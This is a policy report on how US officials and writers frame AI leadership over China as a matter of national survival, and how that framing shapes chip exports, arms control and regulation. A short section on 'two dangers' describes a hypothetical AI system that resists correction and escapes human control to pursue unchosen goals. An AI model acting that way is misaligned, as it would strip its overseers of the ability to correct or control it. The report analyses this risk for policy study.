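# National-Survival Framing of AI Leadership: Its Effects on Compute Policy and Arms Control

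## The claim that a country must lead in AI to survive

Survival framing is the claim that a state which loses the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) will lose its independence or its political system, not just money or influence. American officials and strategists who make this claim are mostly talking about China. Governments normally decide whom to sell chips to, how fast to build, and whether to sign an agreement with a rival by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Where an audience accepts the survival claim, these decisions start to look like matters of national defence, a process that political scientists call securitization. People who accept the claim still disagree about what to do. Some want to keep the best chips out of China, while others want to sell chips abroad so that foreign customers keep depending on American technology. Some also think that an unrestrained race is itself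 a likely cause of national disaster.

### Chips, models and the tools of policy

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, over weeks or months, until its output is good. This takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so compute is expensive and fairly hard to hide. The United States and China together house 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

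Advanced chips are the processors that do this work for the leading models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best known of them, including the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell series. In 2021 Schmidt and Work warned in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that a single plant, separated from China by only 110 miles of water, manufactured the vast majority of cutting-edge chips.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable today. Mythos, a frontier model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was so good at finding holes in cyber-defences that Anthropic said it could not release the model publicly.

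The claim that a country must lead in AI to survive usually concerns what the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could do to the others. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. There is no agreed test for either, and experts differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

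An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Chips are easier to control this way than most parts of AI because few firms make them and customs officers can stop a physical shipment, whereas anyone with a copy of a finished model can send it across a border in minutes. The Biden administration barred the export of the most advanced chips to China.

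Arms control covers any agreement between rivals to limit, slow, inspect or coordinate a dangerous capability, from a hotline to a treaty with inspectors. For AI, a demanding agreement might involve reporting data-centre activity to an international body that monitors it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material.

### Three strengths of claim

People mean different things by "we must win the AI race". The mildest version is that AI leadership brings wealth, because the leading country's firms earn the profits and its workers get the productive tools first. A country in second place is poorer than it could have been, but it can buy AI from the leader, as most countries buy airliners. A stronger version is that leadership brings military advantage through better drones, intelligence and cyber-attack. A country in second place then has worse weapons, which is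 serious, though states have lived for centuries beside better-armed neighbours. The strongest version, the survival claim, is that the leader ends up able to overpower or dictate to everyone else, and the loser stops governing itself.

Readers can recognize the survival claim in a speech or document by what the speaker says will happen to the loser. If the loser merely grows more slowly or fights at a disadvantage, the speaker is making one of the two weaker claims, however loud the language. Another sign is how much the speaker values a close second place, which is worth a good deal under the wealth version but almost nothing under the survival version. Words such as "existential", "arms race" and "must win" are weak evidence by themselves, because speakers use them for all three versions.

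Military advantage can be hard to separate from survival, because losing a war can end a state. A reasonable test is whether a rival's lead in AI would by itself destroy the country that fell behind, or whether that would take a war the country might still deter, avoid or survive.

One can also believe that leadership in AI matters a great deal and reject the idea of a race. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called American leadership in AI imperative but added that leading "does not mean winning". They asked what exactly the two countries were racing toward, given that machine learning is a toolbox of methods for everything from recognising images to composing music. Their forecast that AI would improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future now looks too cautious, but their question is still relevant. Anyone who claims that a country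 must lead in AI to survive needs to answer it by identifying a finishing line after which the loser cannot recover.

### What officials have said

The most quoted sentence on the subject is Vladimir Putin's. On 1 September 2017, in a televised lesson for the start of the Russian school year, he told pupils, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017) quotes this translation from the Russian state broadcaster RT in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Taken alone, the sentence implies the survival claim, since the leader would rule every other country. What Putin said next is quoted much less. He called a monopoly in AI "strongly undesirable", according to SBS's *Putin*, and GantNews reports that he promised Russia would share its AI if it took the lead, as it shares its nuclear technology. Russia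 was not leading in AI, so one would expect its president to warn against a monopoly. By 2024 he was emphasizing independence, and said in a speech that Russia must develop its own "sovereign" AI. Schools then taught from that speech, as Meduza reported in *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024).

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, published its final report in 2021. In a letter, its chair, Schmidt, and vice chair, Work, wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They described the stakes as prosperity, security and welfare, together with a contest of values against China's use of AI for surveillance and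 repression. They also feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, which is the military version of the claim. But they did not write in the letter that the United States would cease to be independent if it came second. The commission also told Congress that the country could compete without ending joint AI research with China or severing all technology trade, as Klein reported for the South China Morning Post. This advice suggests that the commission did not think the nation's survival depended on winning.

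Doug Burgum, the US Interior secretary, has come closer to this claim than the commission did. At a House Appropriations subcommittee hearing on 20 May 2025, the Democrat Chellie Pingree criticised his department's cuts and its disregard of climate change. Burgum answered that the administration was focusing on two "existential threats": Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, and "we can't lose the AI arms race to China". Once those were solved, he said, there would be plenty of time to deal with temperature. Columbia Law School's *Interior Secretary Downplays the Risks of Climate Change* confirms the date, and Wegmann's *Doug Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race 'Controls The World'* reports the exchange at length. The next day Burgum told an audience at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump, that "whoever controls the manufacture of intelligence is going to control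 the world."

Before his remark in the House, Burgum had called losing the race an existential threat at a conference in April 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*, and he did so again on 10 September at a gas-industry meeting in Italy. Everyone can picture what a nuclear weapon, the other threat in his pairing, does to a city, but he has not explained how losing the AI race would threaten survival. *Burgum* (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025) reports that when his department was asked how the technology race presents an existential threat to people, the spokesperson did not answer the question and replied that winning was critical "now, and for generations to come". The article also quotes Aaron Bartnick, a technology official under Biden, who pointed out that anyone who believed the contest was existential and short of electricity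 would want power from every source, including wind and solar, while the administration was halting wind farms. Bartnick's point does not show that Burgum is insincere, but it suggests that he was using "existential" partly to argue for fossil fuels.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the bluntest phrase in an interview with Mark Halperin (2026), *Scott Bessent: Donald Trump's Economic Engineer*, which the Wall Street Journal published online on 24 April 2026: "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." This sounds like a claim about survival, but Bessent did not say what would be over. He expected AI to define daily life within "a year, maybe 18 months", and the effects he described were economic, such as small firms getting by on a handful of employees and a set of AI agents. Elsewhere in the interview he said he wanted to "derisk but not decouple" from China, and he called the stakes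 of the coming summit in Beijing "not that high". Halperin noticed the tension between treating China as an existential competitor and treating it as a manageable counterpart, but did not resolve it.

Bessent's other statements that spring make him harder still to classify. Ten days before the interview appeared, at a separate Wall Street Journal event, he put the American lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. On 29 May he told reporters at the White House that China was "trailing substantially", as IANS reported in *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. On 23 June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Within about ten weeks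 he had described life-or-death stakes, a comfortable lead and a lead at risk, so it is safer to classify individual statements than the people who make them.

Many official statements describe AI as a competition without saying that the country must win to survive. Trump's January 2025 order set a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the order as evidence of an arms-race mentality. It may be, but dominance is a benefit of winning, and the order's stated purposes do not include national survival. Trump has also said that AI could "reshape the global balance of power", a military and diplomatic claim. Senator Mike Rounds was also talking about military advantage when he told a Republican audience in 2025 that "we cannot lose this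 race" while discussing missile defence and the code-breaking power of quantum computers, according to the Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025). Chinese experts tend to treat AI as a source of economic growth, closer to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons.

The full survival claim, with an account of what would happen to the losing country and how, hardly appears in these statements. Officeholders assert or hint that a country must lead in AI to survive, but the detailed arguments come from essayists and company heads such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and Marc Andreessen.

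### Two dangers that share a name

"Existential" has a second meaning in AI debates, and confusing it with the first causes trouble. Burgum and Bessent fear that a rival will win, in which case the harm would come from a hostile government with better AI and fall on the losing side. Other speakers fear that a system capable enough to resist correction will escape everyone's control and pursue goals nobody chose, and it would matter little which country built it. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, described this second risk as a shared one when he spoke at the US Capitol in April 2026, saying, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

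One way to tell whether a speaker fears a rival or loss of control is to ask whether he would be reassured to learn that his own country was certain to build the most powerful AI system first. Someone who fears a rival would be greatly relieved, but someone who fears loss of control would want to know how fast the builders were going and what they had tested, and might be more alarmed than before if the lead had come from skipping tests.

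Many people fear both a rival and losing control of AI, and which fear is stronger matters for policy. Those who mainly fear a rival have reason to speed up AI development at home and obstruct it abroad. Fear of losing control favours testing and slowing down, preferably with the rival doing the same, because one careless laboratory anywhere could cause that loss. Specialists have not settled how to weigh the two fears either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race toward it.

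Fear of a rival does not rule out every agreement with it. Governments find misuse by criminals or terrorists the easiest AI risk to discuss, because neither side has to admit fearing the other or its own laboratories. In May 2026 the American and Chinese delegations in Beijing talked about keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent told an interviewer that day that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

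### Who decides

The US president sets the direction of AI policy, largely through executive orders that a successor can revoke, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. White House advisers draft much of the policy. In 2025 they included Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, whom the press called the AI czar. Both came from the technology industry. The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls on chips through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The Treasury screens foreign investment in American firms and restricts some American investment in Chinese ones. Under Bessent, it also manages much of the economic relationship with Beijing. Congress passes the laws that underlie the controls, controls the budget and questions officials in public, but it moves slowly, and the executive has wide discretion in granting licences. The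 Pentagon is a large customer and has powers of its own, though courts can limit them. In 2026 it declared Anthropic a threat to the military's supply chain, and a court blocked the resulting ban on government use.

Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's small top leadership group, set overall policy, and ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, carry it out. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, guides data-centre construction; in July 2025 it required new data centres in national hubs to draw 80% of their electricity from clean sources. The Commerce Ministry runs China's export controls, including those on the rare-earth magnets that American industry needs. Outsiders see little of the debates among these bodies. Foreign audiences mostly hear from advisers and scientists who cannot set policy, such as Xue and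 Yi Zeng, the head of an AI-safety institute in Beijing. Both called in April for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development.

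## Why losing the AI race is said to be fatal, and whether it is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case that a country that loses the AI race may not survive as a free one. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted the claim in his 165-page essay series, "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), that superintelligence will be America's "most important national defense project". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in "Machines of Loving Grace" later that year and returned to the subject in two essays in 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen had already published a shorter version in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay against regulating AI for safety.

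All three have money in AI. Aschenbrenner, for instance, later started a hedge fund that manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). These financial interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

### The argument in six premises

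1. Very powerful AI will arrive within a few years.
2. AI will then speed up AI research, so a small lead will grow into a large one.
3. The leading country can convert its lead into military and political dominance.
4. That dominance will last, because nobody will be able to catch up.
5. China is racing for the same prize and would abuse it.
6. The winner can control the AI that it builds.

If all six are true, a democracy that comes second could lose its independence for good. The central claim is that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to every rival. According to Transformer, this idea became popular in Washington after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, together with "short timelines" (AGI is imminent) and "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly).

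If each of the argument's six premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. But a 26% chance of losing national independence would still justify enormous expense. So one doubtful premise is not enough to reject the argument, unless that premise is very doubtful or the race brings comparable dangers.

Andreessen relies on fewer of these premises than the other two, since his argument requires neither superintelligence nor a sudden acceleration. He feared that China would spread its AI across the world through its 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok, and he called Chinese dominance in AI the technology's "single greatest risk". His remedy, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, was for companies to build aggressively without government interference until Western AI achieved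 global dominance. This version is easier to believe, but it mostly describes a loss of influence, and a country whose people use Chinese apps still governs itself.

### Is very powerful AI near?

Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence close behind, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports. Amodei writes of "powerful AI", which he pictures as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecast rests on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more compute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says powerful AI will probably arrive if these laws hold for only another year or two.

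The evidence for this premise has become stronger since 2024. Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also cites Anthropic's Mythos as proof that AI is already a tool that matters to national strategy. Some in the Trump administration disagree about what is coming. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". "Proven wrong" seems much too strong given what models can now do.

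Still, AI's skill at coding and hacking is imperfect evidence of its skill in other fields. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs, so a model can practice a vast number of times and learn from the results. Testing a new submarine detector, by contrast, takes months at sea. AI could therefore become capable at software early and in the fields that decide wars considerably later.

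### Does a small lead grow?

AI progress could accelerate because AI research is intellectual work. Once models can do it, each generation helps design the next, which is better at the research. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence about a year after AGI and thought that only months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), warns of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses its AI to pull further ahead and the rest find it hard to catch up.

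By 2026 part of this loop existed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI. The figure concerns a company that sells the models, and it covers only programming, which is one part of research. If programming takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. When *p* is one half, better programming can at most double the speed of research. To go faster, AI has to take over other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, and the experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips. Anthropic has also released what Amodei calls "initial internal data" on the possibility of models that build better models on their own. Together, this evidence makes a real speed-up likely, but its size remains very uncertain.

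Even a large speed-up helps the follower as well as the leader, so a lead can grow in capability while staying the same in time. If two laboratories are on the same path and one is three months behind, it stays three months behind, but the difference in capability depends on how fast both are moving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *t* months makes the leader 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, the leader is about 19% more capable when capability doubles once a year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month.

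Aschenbrenner's argument requires only this widening gap in capability. Amodei's claim of a runaway advantage is stronger because it also requires the time lag to grow. The lag could grow if the leader kept its best models to itself and used them for research. It would not grow if the follower could steal or copy those models, and Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could do so.

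### From a better model to a defeated nuclear power

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main example of what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to entrench it, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth and better sensors. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. Amodei says a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

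The Gulf War differs from this forecast because the coalition already had its weapons in the field and crews who knew how to use them. If a model designs a better missile, engineers still have to build and test a prototype, factories have to produce it in quantity, and an army has to learn to fight with it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that the advantage may go to whichever country fields AI across its forces fastest, and says that the American military can take over a year just to certify a vendor and its model. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten much of this process. He also suggests methods that need hardly any factories, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, or small drone swarms that threaten its leaders.

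Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do. A country that can destroy its attacker's cities is very hard to conquer or dictate to, so AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence for either of them to lose its independence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do this. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would stealthily sabotage missiles, and factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

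James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter for Perry World House and RAND, disagrees. According to the editors' summary, he thinks AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. An attacker cannot rehearse such a strike in the real world. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and add other ways of delivering a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

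Destroying every launcher is hard even for an attacker with very reliable weapons. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker can destroy each with 99% reliability. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At least one launcher would probably survive, and its missiles may kill millions of people. But the attempts may not be independent. A cyber-attack on a shared command network could disable many launchers at once, which makes hacking a more serious threat to deterrence than any number of small drones.

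Amodei is less sure than Aschenbrenner. He is not "totally sure" that deterrence would hold, and lists possible attacks on submarines, the people who operate nuclear weapons and the satellites that detect launches. He grants that none of these may be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk. He also suggests that a country could take over another with surveillance and propaganda alone, without a nuclear response ever making sense. This is hard to assess because no country has lost its independence that way, but a government that saw it coming could at least keep the foreign AI out.

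Political dominance also takes more than superior weapons. Armies with far better equipment have lost limited wars to opponents who cared more about the outcome, as the United States did in Vietnam. The claim that a lead in AI would let one country dominate another is therefore most plausible when the other is a small state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and least plausible between the United States and China, the two countries people usually have in mind.

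Leaders may believe the claim whether or not it is true, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to Perry World House and RAND, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it might attack first.

### How long would a lead last?

There is no agreed measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones. One method is to find a Chinese model that performs about as well as a known American model and compare their release dates. Aschenbrenner did this in 2024 with Yi-Large, a Chinese model that reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 on LMSys, a public ranking based on users' votes, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. In 2026 The Cipher Brief put the gap at two to three months, without giving a source or method. Bessent estimated it in April at three to six months.

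These figures suggest that the gap has shrunk, but they are too rough to support much more. Comparing release dates also misses the best models when laboratories withhold them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Two countries whose public models are three months apart could have private models that are further apart or closer together.

The gap in compute is wider. Amodei says that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. American private investment in AI was almost $286 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, so the true ratio is probably well below 23 to 1. If AI comes to do most AI research, the country with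 more chips can run more artificial researchers, which could widen the gap in models. This seems the best reason to expect an American lead to last.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warned against counting on chips to hold China back. He argued that China could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. He also pointed out that it had added roughly as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the whole United States has. A country short of good chips may catch up by using more inferior ones if it can quickly build the power stations to run them.

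The nuclear precedent suggests that a lead does not become permanent by itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States could perhaps have tried to prevent this by force, but chose not to. An AI leader would face the same choice. To make its dominance last, it would have to stop its rivals from building powerful AI, by sabotage or by threats that a nuclear power might resist. The Cipher Brief article goes further, arguing that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. That is true of progress so far, but progress could still accelerate suddenly.

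The argument for permanence is stronger when applied to a government's power over its own people. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that obedient machines and automated surveillance would remove this check. But a dictatorship would not have to win the race for this to happen. Amodei points out that even if several countries had powerful AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people indefinitely.

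### Is China racing for AGI?

China's official plans give little sign that it is racing to build superintelligence. The AI+ initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI applications through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is cautious wording for a goal on which national survival supposedly depends. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

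Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reads the AI+ plan as a continuation of the Communist Party's long-standing practice of asking how a technology can serve its goals over the next five years. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration" instead. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, and think a truly general AI must be able to act in the physical world.

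Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, goes further and calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that it misdescribes China and may also be self-fulfilling, since a country that hears its rival declare a race has reason to join one. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with him and others, so the two are not independent sources. His warning that American talk could push China into a race also concedes that China is capable of racing, so its present plans offer only limited reassurance.

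The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but so far they have much less money to do it with than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese laboratories have not bet everything on scale partly because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, more chips could change what these companies attempt.

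Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and did not claim that China was already making an all-out effort. He compared China with Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared but was competing seriously a year and a half later. China's plans, written for ordinary economic purposes, undermine the common claim in Washington that China is running this race today, but they cannot refute a prediction about how its government will react to something it has not seen yet.

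China's record helps in judging whether it would abuse a lead. Amodei cites its surveillance state and its use of AI in repressing the Uyghurs, and thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims. This is good evidence of what the Party would do with powerful AI at home, but weaker evidence that it would conquer or dictate to distant countries. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Party's intentions. Amodei also worries about others holding such power, including democratic governments and AI companies, his own industry among them.

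### Can the winner control what it builds?

Winning the AI race saves a country only if its AI does what the country wants. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend and keep pursuing them as it becomes more capable. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought alignment was difficult but probably achievable. Amodei is optimistic that training, inspection of models' inner workings, safeguards and legislation can together deal with the risk, though he worries about the least responsible companies.

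Max Tegmark, a physicist and a critic of the race, attacks this premise in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay. Amodei had proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they needed, and then offer them a share in the benefits if they became democratic. Tegmark objects that nobody has shown how to control the AI the entente would be hurrying to build. He says much of what is now called alignment only aims to stop language models from producing unwanted output. He compares companies that promise to solve the larger problem of control in time to the sellers of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol who played down the risks of their products.

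The size of the lead also matters. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States might have to pause for six months in the middle of the acceleration to make sure its systems were safe. A two-year lead would allow that, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". If the estimate of two to three months is anywhere near right, by his own reasoning the country is close to the situation he most feared. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He said that America had to stay ahead and also protect against its own systems, and admitted that the attempt might be futile.

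### Which premises matter most

The argument that losing the AI race is fatal depends most on the claim that AI will speed up AI research. If it does not, a lead of a few months is a commercial advantage, governments have years to see new weapons coming, and the country behind has time to catch up. The evidence from 2026 makes some speed-up likely, but it does not establish one large enough to turn a lead of a few months into dominance.

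The weakest premise is that a lead in AI would give a country power over a nuclear-armed rival. That would require a strike that nobody can test and that has to work almost perfectly the first time. The claim that China is already racing for AGI is also poorly supported, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because China could start racing later.

Amodei answers doubts about nuclear deterrence by saying that the stakes are too high to gamble. They are also too high to gamble on control. A country that builds superintelligence first but cannot control it loses its independence as surely as one that comes second, and a tighter race leaves less time to prevent this. Anyone who wants to race because the stakes are so high therefore has to explain why risking an uncontrollable system is a smaller gamble than relying on deterrence.

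## What the survival claim does to AI policy at home

A claim about national survival can change policy even if it is wrong, as long as the right people believe it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde explained how in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the 1998 book behind most later work on securitization. A speaker with some authority says that something precious will not survive unless the government acts urgently. Once an audience accepts this, the government does things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as working in secret or setting aside rules it normally has to follow.

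Securitization theory is about persuasion and leaves open whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply it to the United States in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* and stress that successful securitization shows only that the speaker was convincing. A speaker who convinces no one has made only what the theory calls a securitizing move, which has no further effect.

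Most speakers in the American debate on AI are officials and company heads. They want to protect American independence or democracy from the threat of a Chinese lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, a governance researcher who calls the race story a dangerous fiction, as saying that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

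The audience for the survival claim depends on the policy measure. For an executive order, it may be only the president and a few advisers. For a law, it is Congress, and for a data centre, it includes county officials and nearby residents. The claim can therefore persuade the White House but still fail to win local approval for a data centre.

Exceptional measures are the hardest step to identify, because governments routinely subsidise industries and speed up permits. One sign is that officials waive a rule that would otherwise bind them. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug companies and aircraft makers already meet similar requirements. They think a scheme to register and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

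### What word counts can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also tried to measure securitization. To separate talk of threats from talk of risks, they labelled passages in 25 statements by American agencies, scientific groups and news outlets with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation". A threat comes from an enemy and calls for emergency action, whereas a risk is a standing hazard that regulators manage, like unsafe medicines. In Biden's order, regulation accounted for 20.32% of the labels and militarization for 1.60%. In a report by the NSCAI, the commission that Schmidt and Work led, regulation accounted for 3.34% and militarization for 10.67%, and China came up 696 times.

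A security commission would probably write more about adversaries than the White House would in an order on safe AI. The counts also can't be used to identify the survival claim, since the NSCAI's leaders wrote about China at length without saying that the United States would lose its independence. Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but the sample was too small to show whether the party in power or the type of institution explained the difference.

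Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They slid a window of 15 words along each text and counted how often two terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

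Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they only appear together. In the European texts, "safety" scored highest with "health" (0.52). In the American texts, it scored highest with "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for safety and security, and it scored highest with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that all three governments treat AI as a security matter but govern different things: a product to certify in Europe, a system to make reliable in the United States, and a social order to keep stable in China.

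The evidence for the American result is weaker than it looks. According to the study's counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just 15 windows, the number that a single use produces as a 15-word window slides past it. So the two strongest American associations seem to rest on one use of each word. The study also measures which words appear near "safety", rather than talk of races or survival, and its American texts include Biden's order, which Trump has revoked.

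Its general idea is still useful. If governments respond to an alarm with the tools they already have, then persuading officials that AI is a security matter does not settle how they will respond, and an administration that likes deregulation will probably deregulate.

### What companies ask for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and companies used the China argument to support a wide range of requests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, quotes the submissions of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and to help with electricity, saying American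 developers might otherwise have to move abroad. Amazon said open markets served national security best. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

Abiri relies on selected quotations rather than counts, so the article shows that large companies use the argument but not how much it influenced the plan. The article is more helpful on the argument's logic. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri points out that even if winning matters, the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed is worth more than the protection the rules gave.

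Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, the article cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The evidence on the second is thinner, since much of the research on whether regulation harms innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to rules on testing AI models. The third depends on which rule is dropped, because removing a duplicate form doesn't reduce safety, but removing a test for help with biological weapons could endanger the country that the race is meant to protect.

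Companies that win these arguments get lighter regulation, faster access to electricity and more government business. While the heads of Palantir and Scale AI were warning Washington about China, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won a $249 million deal, according to Transformer. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that America must win "the AI War". Abiri adds that politicians benefit too, because a race is easier to explain to voters than a trade-off.

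The argument is also older than the AI it now protects. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates the industry's use of an AI arms race against regulation to the mid-2010s. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. People now defend large language models in almost the same words, which suggests that the argument is a response more to the threat of regulation than to anything particular about AI.

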